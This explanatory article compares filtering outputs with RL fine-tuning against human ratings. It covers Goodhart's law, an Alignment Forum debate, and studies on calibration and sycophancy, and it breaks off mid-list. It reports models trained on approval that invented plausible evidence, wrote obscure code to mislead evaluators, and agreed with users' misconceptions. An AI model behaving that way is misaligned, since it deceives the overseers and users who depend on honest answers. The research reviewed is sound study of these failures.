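# Filtering a language model's outputs or training it with reinforcement learning: which better keeps the qualities human raters intend

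## How outputs are filtered and how models are trained on ratings

People who build language models collect human ratings of the models' outputs and can use those ratings in two ways. They can filter, which means leaving the model as it is, generating several outputs and keeping the ones that score well. Or they can use reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the model's weights until its outputs score well. This second method is called RL fine-tuning, and it is the central step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

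Raters want an output to have some intended quality, usually truth or usefulness. Often they cannot check for it directly, so they judge by proxy features they can see, such as a confident tone or an argument that looks well reasoned. In most human writing, these features correlate somewhat with the intended quality, which is why the ratings are worth collecting. But optimising hard enough for the visible features separates them from the intended quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimises it. Alignment researchers disagree about whether filtering causes less of this separation than RL fine-tuning, and much of the disagreement is about the details of how the two procedures work.

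### From comparisons to a score

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The probability of the whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any particular long output is extremely improbable. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the output has a probability of about one in 10<sup>29</sup>. For any prompt, the model thus defines a probability distribution over complete outputs, and each response is a new draw from it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) accordingly treats a whole output as a single action that earns a single score.

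Most ratings are comparisons, in which a rater reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. This is much easier than writing a good answer, but the resulting data are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives 60 to 75% as the usual rate of agreement between human annotators.

Nobody can afford to show a human every output that an optimisation run produces. Developers therefore train a reward model on the comparisons. This is a second model, usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the proxy score. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers one output depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small:

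$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the proxy score, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. An output that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

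Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to recentre each reward model, setting the starting model's average score to zero, before comparing them. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt also cancels, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 3 on one question therefore need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another.

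### Filtering

Best-of-n is the simplest form of filtering. For a given prompt, the software draws n outputs from the base model (the model before the optimisation in question), runs each through the reward model, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The base model's weights don't change. Lambert reports that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which use extra computation on each query.

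The term "rejection sampling" can mislead because it has two meanings. Coste and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-n, but Lambert reserves it for a procedure in which developers also fine-tune the model on the winning outputs, which makes it a form of training.

Threshold filtering fixes a minimum score instead of a number of draws. The software draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose proxy score reaches the minimum. If a fraction $p$ of the base model's outputs reach it, this takes $1/p$ draws on average. Outputs that reach the minimum keep the same relative probabilities they had under the base model, even if some score far higher than others, which is why people also call the method conditioning. Best-of-n still favours the higher score among such outputs. The proxy score's lack of a fixed zero also matters more for a threshold, since one minimum for all prompts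 may be strict on some questions and lax on others. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so it avoids this problem.

### RL fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning uses the same reward model in a loop:

1. The current model generates outputs for a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each output.
3. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, such as the average for the batch, and adjusts the weights to make outputs above the baseline more probable and outputs below it less so.
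4. The loop starts again with the adjusted model.

Reinforcement learning differs from filtering at step 4. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very close to the base model, because every candidate is a sample from that model. In reinforcement learning, each round starts from the model produced by the previous round, so over thousands of rounds the search can reach outputs that the base model would almost never generate.

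To limit this, developers add a charge for moving away from the base model, the KL penalty. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, the first term is its average proxy score, and the second is its KL divergence from the base model multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that the developer chooses. With $\beta$ at zero nothing in the objective holds the model back, and with $\beta$ very large it hardly responds to the ratings. In practice the software applies the charge output by output, subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ from each score. An output that the trained model produces ten times as readily as the base model did therefore loses $2.3\beta$ points.

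This penalty is easy to confuse with a separate constraint in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO limits how far the model moves from its recent version in a single update. This slows the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't pull it back.

If the restraint is too weak, training can reach overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the intended quality falls. Lambert gives two kinds of example: long, confident replies that score well but are no more helpful than before, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model.

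The training recipes built around this core have become much more complex. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, was trained in three stages: imitation of demonstrations, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and in mathematics and coding the reward often comes from an automatic check of the answer instead of a learned score. Training for qualities that no program can check still uses a learned score, and Lambert finds that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty.

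### Measuring how far the outputs have moved

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

If the base model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the optimised model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the optimised model always answered "yes", the divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum possible when the base model splits evenly between two answers.

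The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.51. In the order that RLHF uses, the divergence rises sharply when the trained model puts probability on answers to which the base model gave very little. Raising an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in two adds about 2.8 nats. No one can sum over every possible text, so developers estimate the divergence by drawing outputs from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities.

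Filtering does not change the model's weights, but it changes the distribution of outputs that users see, and KL divergence can measure that change too. If a filter keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, and a fraction $p$ of outputs pass, each passing output becomes more probable by a factor of $1/p$. The divergence from the unfiltered distribution is therefore $-\log p$, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains. If one output in a hundred passes, the divergence is about 4.6 nats.

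For best-of-n, give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the base model's outputs that score below it. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of n draws has rank density $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The distance grows logarithmically with n, so large distances take very many draws. Reaching ten nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt.

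Many papers treat the formula as an exact equality, but it is exact only if ties in rank never occur, and ties do occur whenever the same output can come up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound. Their counterexample is the 50/50 model again, with "yes" as the higher-scoring answer. Best-of-n returns "no" only if all n draws are "no", which has probability $1/2^n$, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while at n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. They also proved that the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely single output. If no output is likelier than one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats. The formula should usually be accurate enough for paragraphs of free text, but it can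 be badly wrong for one-word answers.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose someone asks in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun. The right answer is January. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the base model has only four possible answers. Assume also that the reward model was trained on ratings from people who liked a full explanation and did not look up the date.

| Answer | Proxy score | Base model | Best-of-4 | After five training updates |
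|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure." | 0 | 40% | 3% | 8% |
| "Early January." (right) | 1 | 30% | 21% | 15% |
| January, with a correct account of the orbit (right) | 2 | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| July, with a fluent argument from summer heat (wrong) | 3 | 20% | 59% | 64% |
| *Average proxy score* | | 1.10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| *Chance of a right answer* | | 40% | 38% | 28% |

If a best-of-4 run draws each answer once, the reward model ranks the argument for July highest, and the user sees it. Over many runs, the outcomes follow the fourth column. July wins unless all four draws miss it, which has probability 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. The user sees "I'm not sure" only if all four draws produce it. Neither the sampling nor the ranking checks the date, so filtering doesn't protect here against what the raters overlooked. But filtering leaves the base model unchanged, so turning the filter off restores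 the distribution in the third column.

Training instead changes the model's probabilities for the same four answers. Suppose, as a stand-in for a real algorithm, that each update multiplies an answer's probability by 1.2 for every point of its proxy score, then rescales the four probabilities to sum to one. The probability of July rises from 20% to 28% after one update, 64% after five, and 99% after twenty. A KL penalty would stop the increase before that point. Under ideal conditions, the result would be a reweighted copy of the base model, which makes training more like filtering than it first appears.

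The table covers only one question, so it leaves out a large difference between the two methods. Filtering selects which answer a user sees without changing the model, while training changes the weights that the model uses for every question. An update that makes a fluent argument for July more likely may also make fluent arguments about medicines or tax law more likely, even if the training batch included no prompts on those subjects.

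### What to hold equal

Any method looks safe when it has optimised very little. Best-of-2 will seldom do much harm, and neither will ten steps of reinforcement learning. In a comment on Buck's (2022) AI Alignment Forum post, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Erik Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because people almost never filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. Jenner wanted the two methods compared at the same level of quality, as measured by the proxy.

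The fair way to compare filtering with reinforcement learning is to apply both with the same reward model and prompts until their average proxy scores are equal, then measure the intended quality independently. Gao and colleagues use the proxy score as the basis for comparison because both methods optimise it directly.

The last two columns of the table pass the first half of the test, since both have an average proxy score of 2.32. Best-of-4 gives a right answer 38% of the time and the trained model 28%. If the answers with the highest and lowest scores had been the right ones instead, the same table would give 62% for best-of-4 and 72% for the trained model. Two methods with the same average score can spread their scores differently, and which spread is better depends on which scores the good answers get. Buck made the general point that nobody can say which method does worse at a given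 reward level without further assumptions about how the score and the true value vary together.

Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would be a different test. In the table they are close, at 0.59 nats for best-of-4 and 0.53 for the idealised training, but Gao and colleagues found that in practice reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same optimisation. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the score. For example, a model that drifted from British to American spelling would diverge further but might not score any higher. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. At equal KL, then, the trained model will usually have the lower proxy score, and if it did better on intended quality, that might only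 be because it had optimised less.

Best-of-n generates n answers to every query for as long as the product runs, whereas training does most of its computation at the start, so which method uses less computation depends on how many queries the developer expects. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours of A100 GPU time to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, for which the formula gives a distance of 8.4 nats. OpenAI judged best-of-n more efficient per nat than training over small distances, but less efficient in computation over large ones.

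Compute also limits the equal-score test, which covers only the scores that both methods can reach. Training can raise the average proxy score to a level that the base model reaches so rarely that filtering would need an impractical number of draws to match it.

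## The argument that filtering keeps what raters intended

On 14 December 2022, in the post that drew Erik Jenner's comment, Buck compared RL fine-tuning with other ways of getting useful work from a language model, such as generating 100 outputs and having a second model pick the best. Buck didn't think RL fine-tuning was any worse than these, and hadn't yet heard a compelling argument from the many people who did. A commenter who goes by davidad offered one, with four premises:

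1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, raters approve of an invented answer that looks impressively well reasoned much more than they approve of "I don't know".
2. Text prediction preserves some of the correlations in human writing between the proxy features raters respond to and the qualities those features stand for.
3. RL fine-tuning pushes to break these correlations, because it optimises the proxy features.
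4. Filtering finished outputs also optimises, but it preserves the correlations.

Davidad concluded that outputs that pass a filter are more likely to have the qualities raters thought they were selecting for.

To see how the premises work together, suppose that half of a base model's answers are polished and half are rough, and that 80% of the polished answers and 40% of the rough ones are right. Overall, 60% are right. A filter that passes only polished answers raises this to 80%. Suppose instead that training teaches the model to polish every answer without changing its content. Raters will like these answers as much as the filtered ones, but only 60% will be right. If training made the answers more polished by making the reasoning behind them more careful, however, the trained model could match or beat the filter.

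### Which premises the thread disputed

Buck fully accepted the first two premises, that raters err systematically and that text prediction preserves some useful correlations. The dispute was over whether RL breaks those correlations and whether filtering preserves them. Buck thought davidad might be right about both, but objected that RL with a KL penalty ideally produces a reweighted copy of the base model, which shouldn't generally do more damage than best-of-n. Jenner objected that filtering hard enough to match a trained model's proxy score might destroy the correlations too. LawrenceC granted that RL routinely finds outputs that best-of-n would need about ten trillion draws to reach, but said filtering that hard wasn't clearly safe either. And paulfchristiano thought that without a KL penalty the comparison would depend on details of gradient descent, and wasn't sure which method it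 would favour.

Some commenters changed their minds. Davidad had mistaken the KL penalty for PPO's limit on single updates, and felt slightly better about RLHF after learning that the two are separate. But davidad still saw a trade-off, because a penalty weak enough to let the model respond to ratings also protects the correlations less. Jenner at first agreed that RLHF looked worse than filtering, then became much less sure after considering what the KL penalty does. Sam Marks built a toy model in which training does worse than filtering, but had little confidence in it.

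They also had different gaps in mind. Buck pointed out that Gao and colleagues found much the same relationship between the proxy score and their stand-in for human judgement under both methods. Davidad replied that the important gap was between what a human rater clicks on and what a whole research group would conclude about the same answer with unlimited time. Even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would not close that gap.

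### The four kinds of Goodhart's law

Much of the thread uses a vocabulary that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a metric $M$, and who permits only those states of the world where $M$ is at least some threshold $c$. This is threshold filtering, with outputs in place of states and the proxy score in place of $M$. Manheim and Garrabrant then describe four ways the relationship between $M$ and $G$ can fail.

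The **regressional** effect occurs because the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. Suppose a rater's score is the sum of the answer's quality and the rater's mood. If the two are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, answers that score four points above average will be only two points better than average in quality, on average. High-scoring answers are still better than low-scoring ones, but by less than the difference in their scores. This happens with any metric that isn't exact.

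An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme scores. For example, if ordinary answers with more references tend to be more accurate, a reward model learns to score references highly. The highest scores then go to answers with a reference in every clause, and many of those references may be invented.

In the **causal** case, someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. Writers who understand a subject often explain it in orderly steps, so raters come to trust answers written that way. If developers train a model to lay out every answer in steps, the layout stops being a sign of understanding.

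In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. For example, if a model has acquired the goal of promoting a product and can predict which style raters trust, it can write its promotions in that style.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to the Garrabrant post that the paper expands, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

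Filtering selects among a model's outputs, whereas RL fine-tuning intervenes on the model itself. Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, but causal failures require an intervention. Davidad therefore called causal Goodhart a huge problem for RLHF and no problem for equally powerful filtering, while expecting regressional errors under either method. Jenner suggested how RL could cause such a causal failure. If partly separate mechanisms in the model produce truth and high ratings, training could strengthen the mechanisms for high ratings without strengthening those for truth.

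But breaking a correlation doesn't always lower the quality of the outputs. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests on which students' scores correlate. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the correlation will probably fall because one of the traits behind both scores has changed, but the students need not do worse on either test. If the teacher alters the grades instead, only the metric improves. RL fine-tuning could likewise strengthen whatever in the model produces both sound reasoning and the appearance of it, or it could improve only the appearance. Davidad's third premise depends on the second possibility being common, and the comment gives no evidence on how common it is.

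Critics of filtering worry instead about extremal failures. In the thread under Buck's post, Rohin Shah expected filtering to have worse extremal problems than RL, because filtering can raise the score only by drawing increasingly extreme outputs, while RL can also change how the model produces them. Shah also doubted that it was useful to treat causal and extremal failures as mutually exclusive. Davidad had already answered Jenner's version of this worry by arguing that extremal failure happens only when the answers people approve of most can't also be the most useful. For most questions, Davidad expected that some answers would be both.

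That argument doesn't seem enough to defend filtering if it shows only that such answers exist. A filter returns high-scoring answers in proportion to how often the base model produces them. Davidad accepted that some answers with maximal approval would be minimally useful, and if the base model produces those more often than useful ones, the filter will mostly return them. Jenner suggested this could happen on some questions because raters may prefer simple answers, which they feel surer about judging, and the simplest answer may tend to be false. Jenner thought the outcome would depend on how selective the filter has to be, since one that doesn't need the single most convincing answer might avoid the problem.

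### The "Take 13" case for conditioning

Eight days after Buck's post, Charlie Steiner made a related argument in *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*. In Steiner's "conditioning", developers collect human ratings of texts, put each rating at the front of its text, and train a model to predict the combined sequences. A user who wants a good answer then supplies a high rating and the start of an answer, and the model continues with text of the kind that earned such ratings. This method differs from the threshold filtering described earlier, although it aims at a similar distribution of outputs. It changes the model's weights, but the training objective is still to predict text.

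Steiner expected two benefits. The first was diversity, which helps anyone who wants several suggestions to choose from. RLHF tends to remove variation that affects the score, while a conditioned model is still trained to match the range of texts in its training data. The second was that the user can ask for a high but regularly achieved rating. This resembles quantilisation, choosing at random from the top portion of the options instead of taking the very best. An answer from that range should exploit raters' biases less than the highest-scoring answer would.

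Asking for a moderately high rating is one response to the worry about extreme scores. But the outputs then please raters less, so part of the apparent safety may come from optimising less, as Jenner suspected of filtering in general. Steiner admitted that predicting text conditional on its rating is a much harder problem than the one the model faces in RLHF, and that performance tends to be worse on harder problems, although related methods had been somewhat competitive in research. Steiner also accepted that conditioning still exploits raters somewhat, more so at extreme ratings, and that its advantage was less clear for AI agents acting in the real world.

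A commenter questioned the claim about diversity, pointing out that OpenAI had trained its model text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated outputs, yet its outputs had still become so repetitive that people wrongly blamed RLHF. Steiner replied that imitating a model's own highly rated outputs might amount to a step of RL, but admitted to not understanding how OpenAI had trained the model.

### Why polish and correctness go together

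Both davidad's argument and Steiner's depend on the claim that a text predictor has learned useful correlations from human writing. In the second premise, davidad claims only that prediction preserves *some* of these correlations, and gives internal coherence and consistency with other information in the training text as examples of the underlying qualities. An answer can have both qualities and still be false if it repeats a mistake that is common in that text.

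There are good reasons to expect some correlation between polish and correctness. Someone who understands a subject can usually explain it in order, use its terms correctly and anticipate objections, so the same understanding makes their writing both polished and correct. Editors and reviewers also tend to reject work that is careless in either respect. But these reasons apply less to recent text, since anyone can now use a language model to write polished prose about a subject they don't understand. A model trained on recent text may learn a weaker correlation than one trained on older writing.

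*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes a way for a predictor to pick up the correlation. Writers with different beliefs and styles produced the training text, and the truthful ones share some features. To predict the next words well, a model has to infer from the context what sort of writer produced it. For example, a passage in the formal style of the BBC is more likely to continue with the view that COVID vaccines are safe. The paper reports evidence that models represent a truthful persona internally, and synthetic experiments in which this representation arises from the mix of writers. It leaves open which features the truthful writers share. If these are mostly superficial, a model could continue in a truthful-sounding style without being any more truthful.

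The pretraining loss gives another reason to expect a predictor to reproduce correlations. Suppose a model puts 70% probability on an answer across a set of similar questions, and that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, exactly when no adjustment of this sort would lower its loss. They then assumed that pretraining leaves few easy improvements to make, which seems plausible but was not proved for language models.

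Their experiments support the prediction. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters.

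This is good evidence that text prediction preserves a correlation with truth, but the correlation is between how *often* a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. Raters see only one or two answers, not 50 draws, and judge how those look. A model that gives a certain date in only 10% of its draws may still state it in the same assured sentence each time. In the example about the Earth's orbit, the base model answered July only 20% of the time, which was a useful warning, but the best-of-n filter didn't use that frequency and returned July 59% of the time.

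*Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (2023) comes closer to testing the features that raters see. It examines whether stylistic features alone, without the content, can distinguish truthful answers by GPT-3 models from untruthful ones. The results were promising but limited by the small dataset. The study also found that answers had very similar linguistic profiles across model sizes, and it cites earlier evidence that larger models are more fluent but not always more truthful. Style may therefore help somewhat in identifying which of one model's answers are truthful, but be a poor guide to which model to trust.

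### Where the correlation fails

Some fluent writing is false because its writers wanted to persuade or entertain. Advertising, propaganda and fiction can be as polished as a textbook, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce them too. Filtering for polish can't help select true outputs where the polished writing in the training text is false as often as it is true.

Subjects that few people understand pose a different problem. A model can learn how an expert explanation sounds from millions of documents on other subjects, but it can learn the facts only from the few documents that contain them, so its style should hold up better than its accuracy. This is consistent with the calibration results. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were well calibrated even on a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time. But a calibrated model can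 usually be wrong if it spreads its probability over many answers, and each of those answers can be fluent.

Long reasoning also disrupts calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models work through mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin, so many individual solutions were wrong. A filter that chose the most common answer would do well here. One that chose the best-looking solution might not, and davidad's raters go by how well reasoned an answer looks.

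In practice, the argument may fail most often because the "base" model has already been fine-tuned. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model Mistral with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations and a third version that was then also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is consistent with the damage coming from optimising for preferences rather than from fine-tuning as such, though the comparison covers only one family of models and DPO is not quite RL.

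Newer models show the same loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In the usual chat format, the tuned versions were more accurate, averaging 73% against 68%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 percentage points to 22. For the smallest Gemma 3 model tested, it grew from 6 points to 42. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from RL.

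In the same study, the tuned models gave the same answer 16 to 27 points more confidence, on average, when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. A filter that relies on a model's scores for its own outputs could therefore pass many wrong answers.

A filter on a chat model can preserve only the correlations that earlier training left intact. The second premise is therefore better supported for purely pretrained models than for the instruction-tuned models that most people use. Earlier training also complicates any comparison between the methods, because a developer who filters a chat model's outputs is often combining filtering with earlier RL.

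But RL doesn't have to damage calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary RL for reasoning makes calibration worse, but that adding a penalty for misplaced confidence makes it better. The penalty is the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, so a model that states 90% confidence loses 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The paper also proves that a reward of this kind leads to accurate, well-calibrated predictions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained with RL, such as DeepSeek-R1, state their confidence more accurately than their instruction-tuned counterparts, even outside the main subjects of their training.

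These results are evidence against the third premise as a claim about RL in general, but they don't refute it in the case davidad had in mind, where the reward is human approval. A penalty on misplaced confidence works only if the developer can find out whether the answer was right, and raters who prefer a convincing made-up answer to "I don't know" can't supply that information.

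## Where raters' approval departs from what they intend

Buck accepted davidad's first premise, that raters err systematically, so they didn't debate it. The evidence still matters, because a filter relies on the same ratings as RL fine-tuning. The premise requires raters to err in the same direction on the same kind of answer, since collecting more ratings averages out random errors.

### Training for approval

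*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. It measured how often a model's answers were right and how often people approved of them, before and after RL fine-tuning. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The evaluators, 35 for reading and 10 computing students for programming, earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

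For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, however, evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one human and another. Actual correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

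| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

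The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version kept to one answer and supported it with plausible statistics or quotations. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained version's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

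Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came more from the ratings than from reinforcement learning itself. But the study compared a model before and after PPO and did not test filtering, so it doesn't show whether best-of-n with the same rewards would have misled people less.

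### How much the experiment shows

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut each story to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough to settle the questions. The reward models were not given the story at all. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

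They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened its stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy score rose. They tested only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had milder versions of the same fault. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that might itself encourage dense code.

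The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They said that truncation is common in popular RL software, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document. The second point is partly persuasive because raters often lack that time, but it means the reading task is an experiment on ratings that contain almost no information about truth, a narrower subject than RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

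Filtering wouldn't have solved the problem in the reading task. If a score reflects only how convincing an argument sounds, and more convincing arguments are no more likely to be right, the highest-scoring of 16 arguments will be more convincing than the first but right about as often. The human results are still informative, because arguments trained without any check against the passage fooled evaluators who had the passage and could have checked it.

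### Do raters reward agreement?

A better-studied bias is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested, then looked for a cause in human ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public set of ratings for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They used these labels in a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

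"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions, and compared replies that agreed with replies that corrected the user. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. An explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

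These agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with the user and then applied best-of-n with 4,096 draws, in effect using the filter to produce convincing falsehoods.

A more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, suggests that the bias in ratings varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it, in three sets of human comparisons. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Ties were the most common result in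 all three.

| Kind of claim by the user | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, much of the raters' apparent preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that were plainly wrong, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Both the size and the direction of the bias seem to depend on the raters and their instructions.

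A localised bias can still spread. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters reward agreement for good reasons, but a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train reward models on the datasets to test it.

### One reward model, two methods

Sharma and colleagues also optimised against Claude 2's reward model in both ways. For filtering, they used best-of-n with up to 32 replies from an earlier model, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For reinforcement learning, they tracked sycophancy during the training of Claude 2 itself, and then during the training of an older model with a different reward model. They measured three forms:

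- **Answer sycophancy**: the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- **Mimicry sycophancy**: the user credits a poem to the wrong poet, and the model repeats the mistake.
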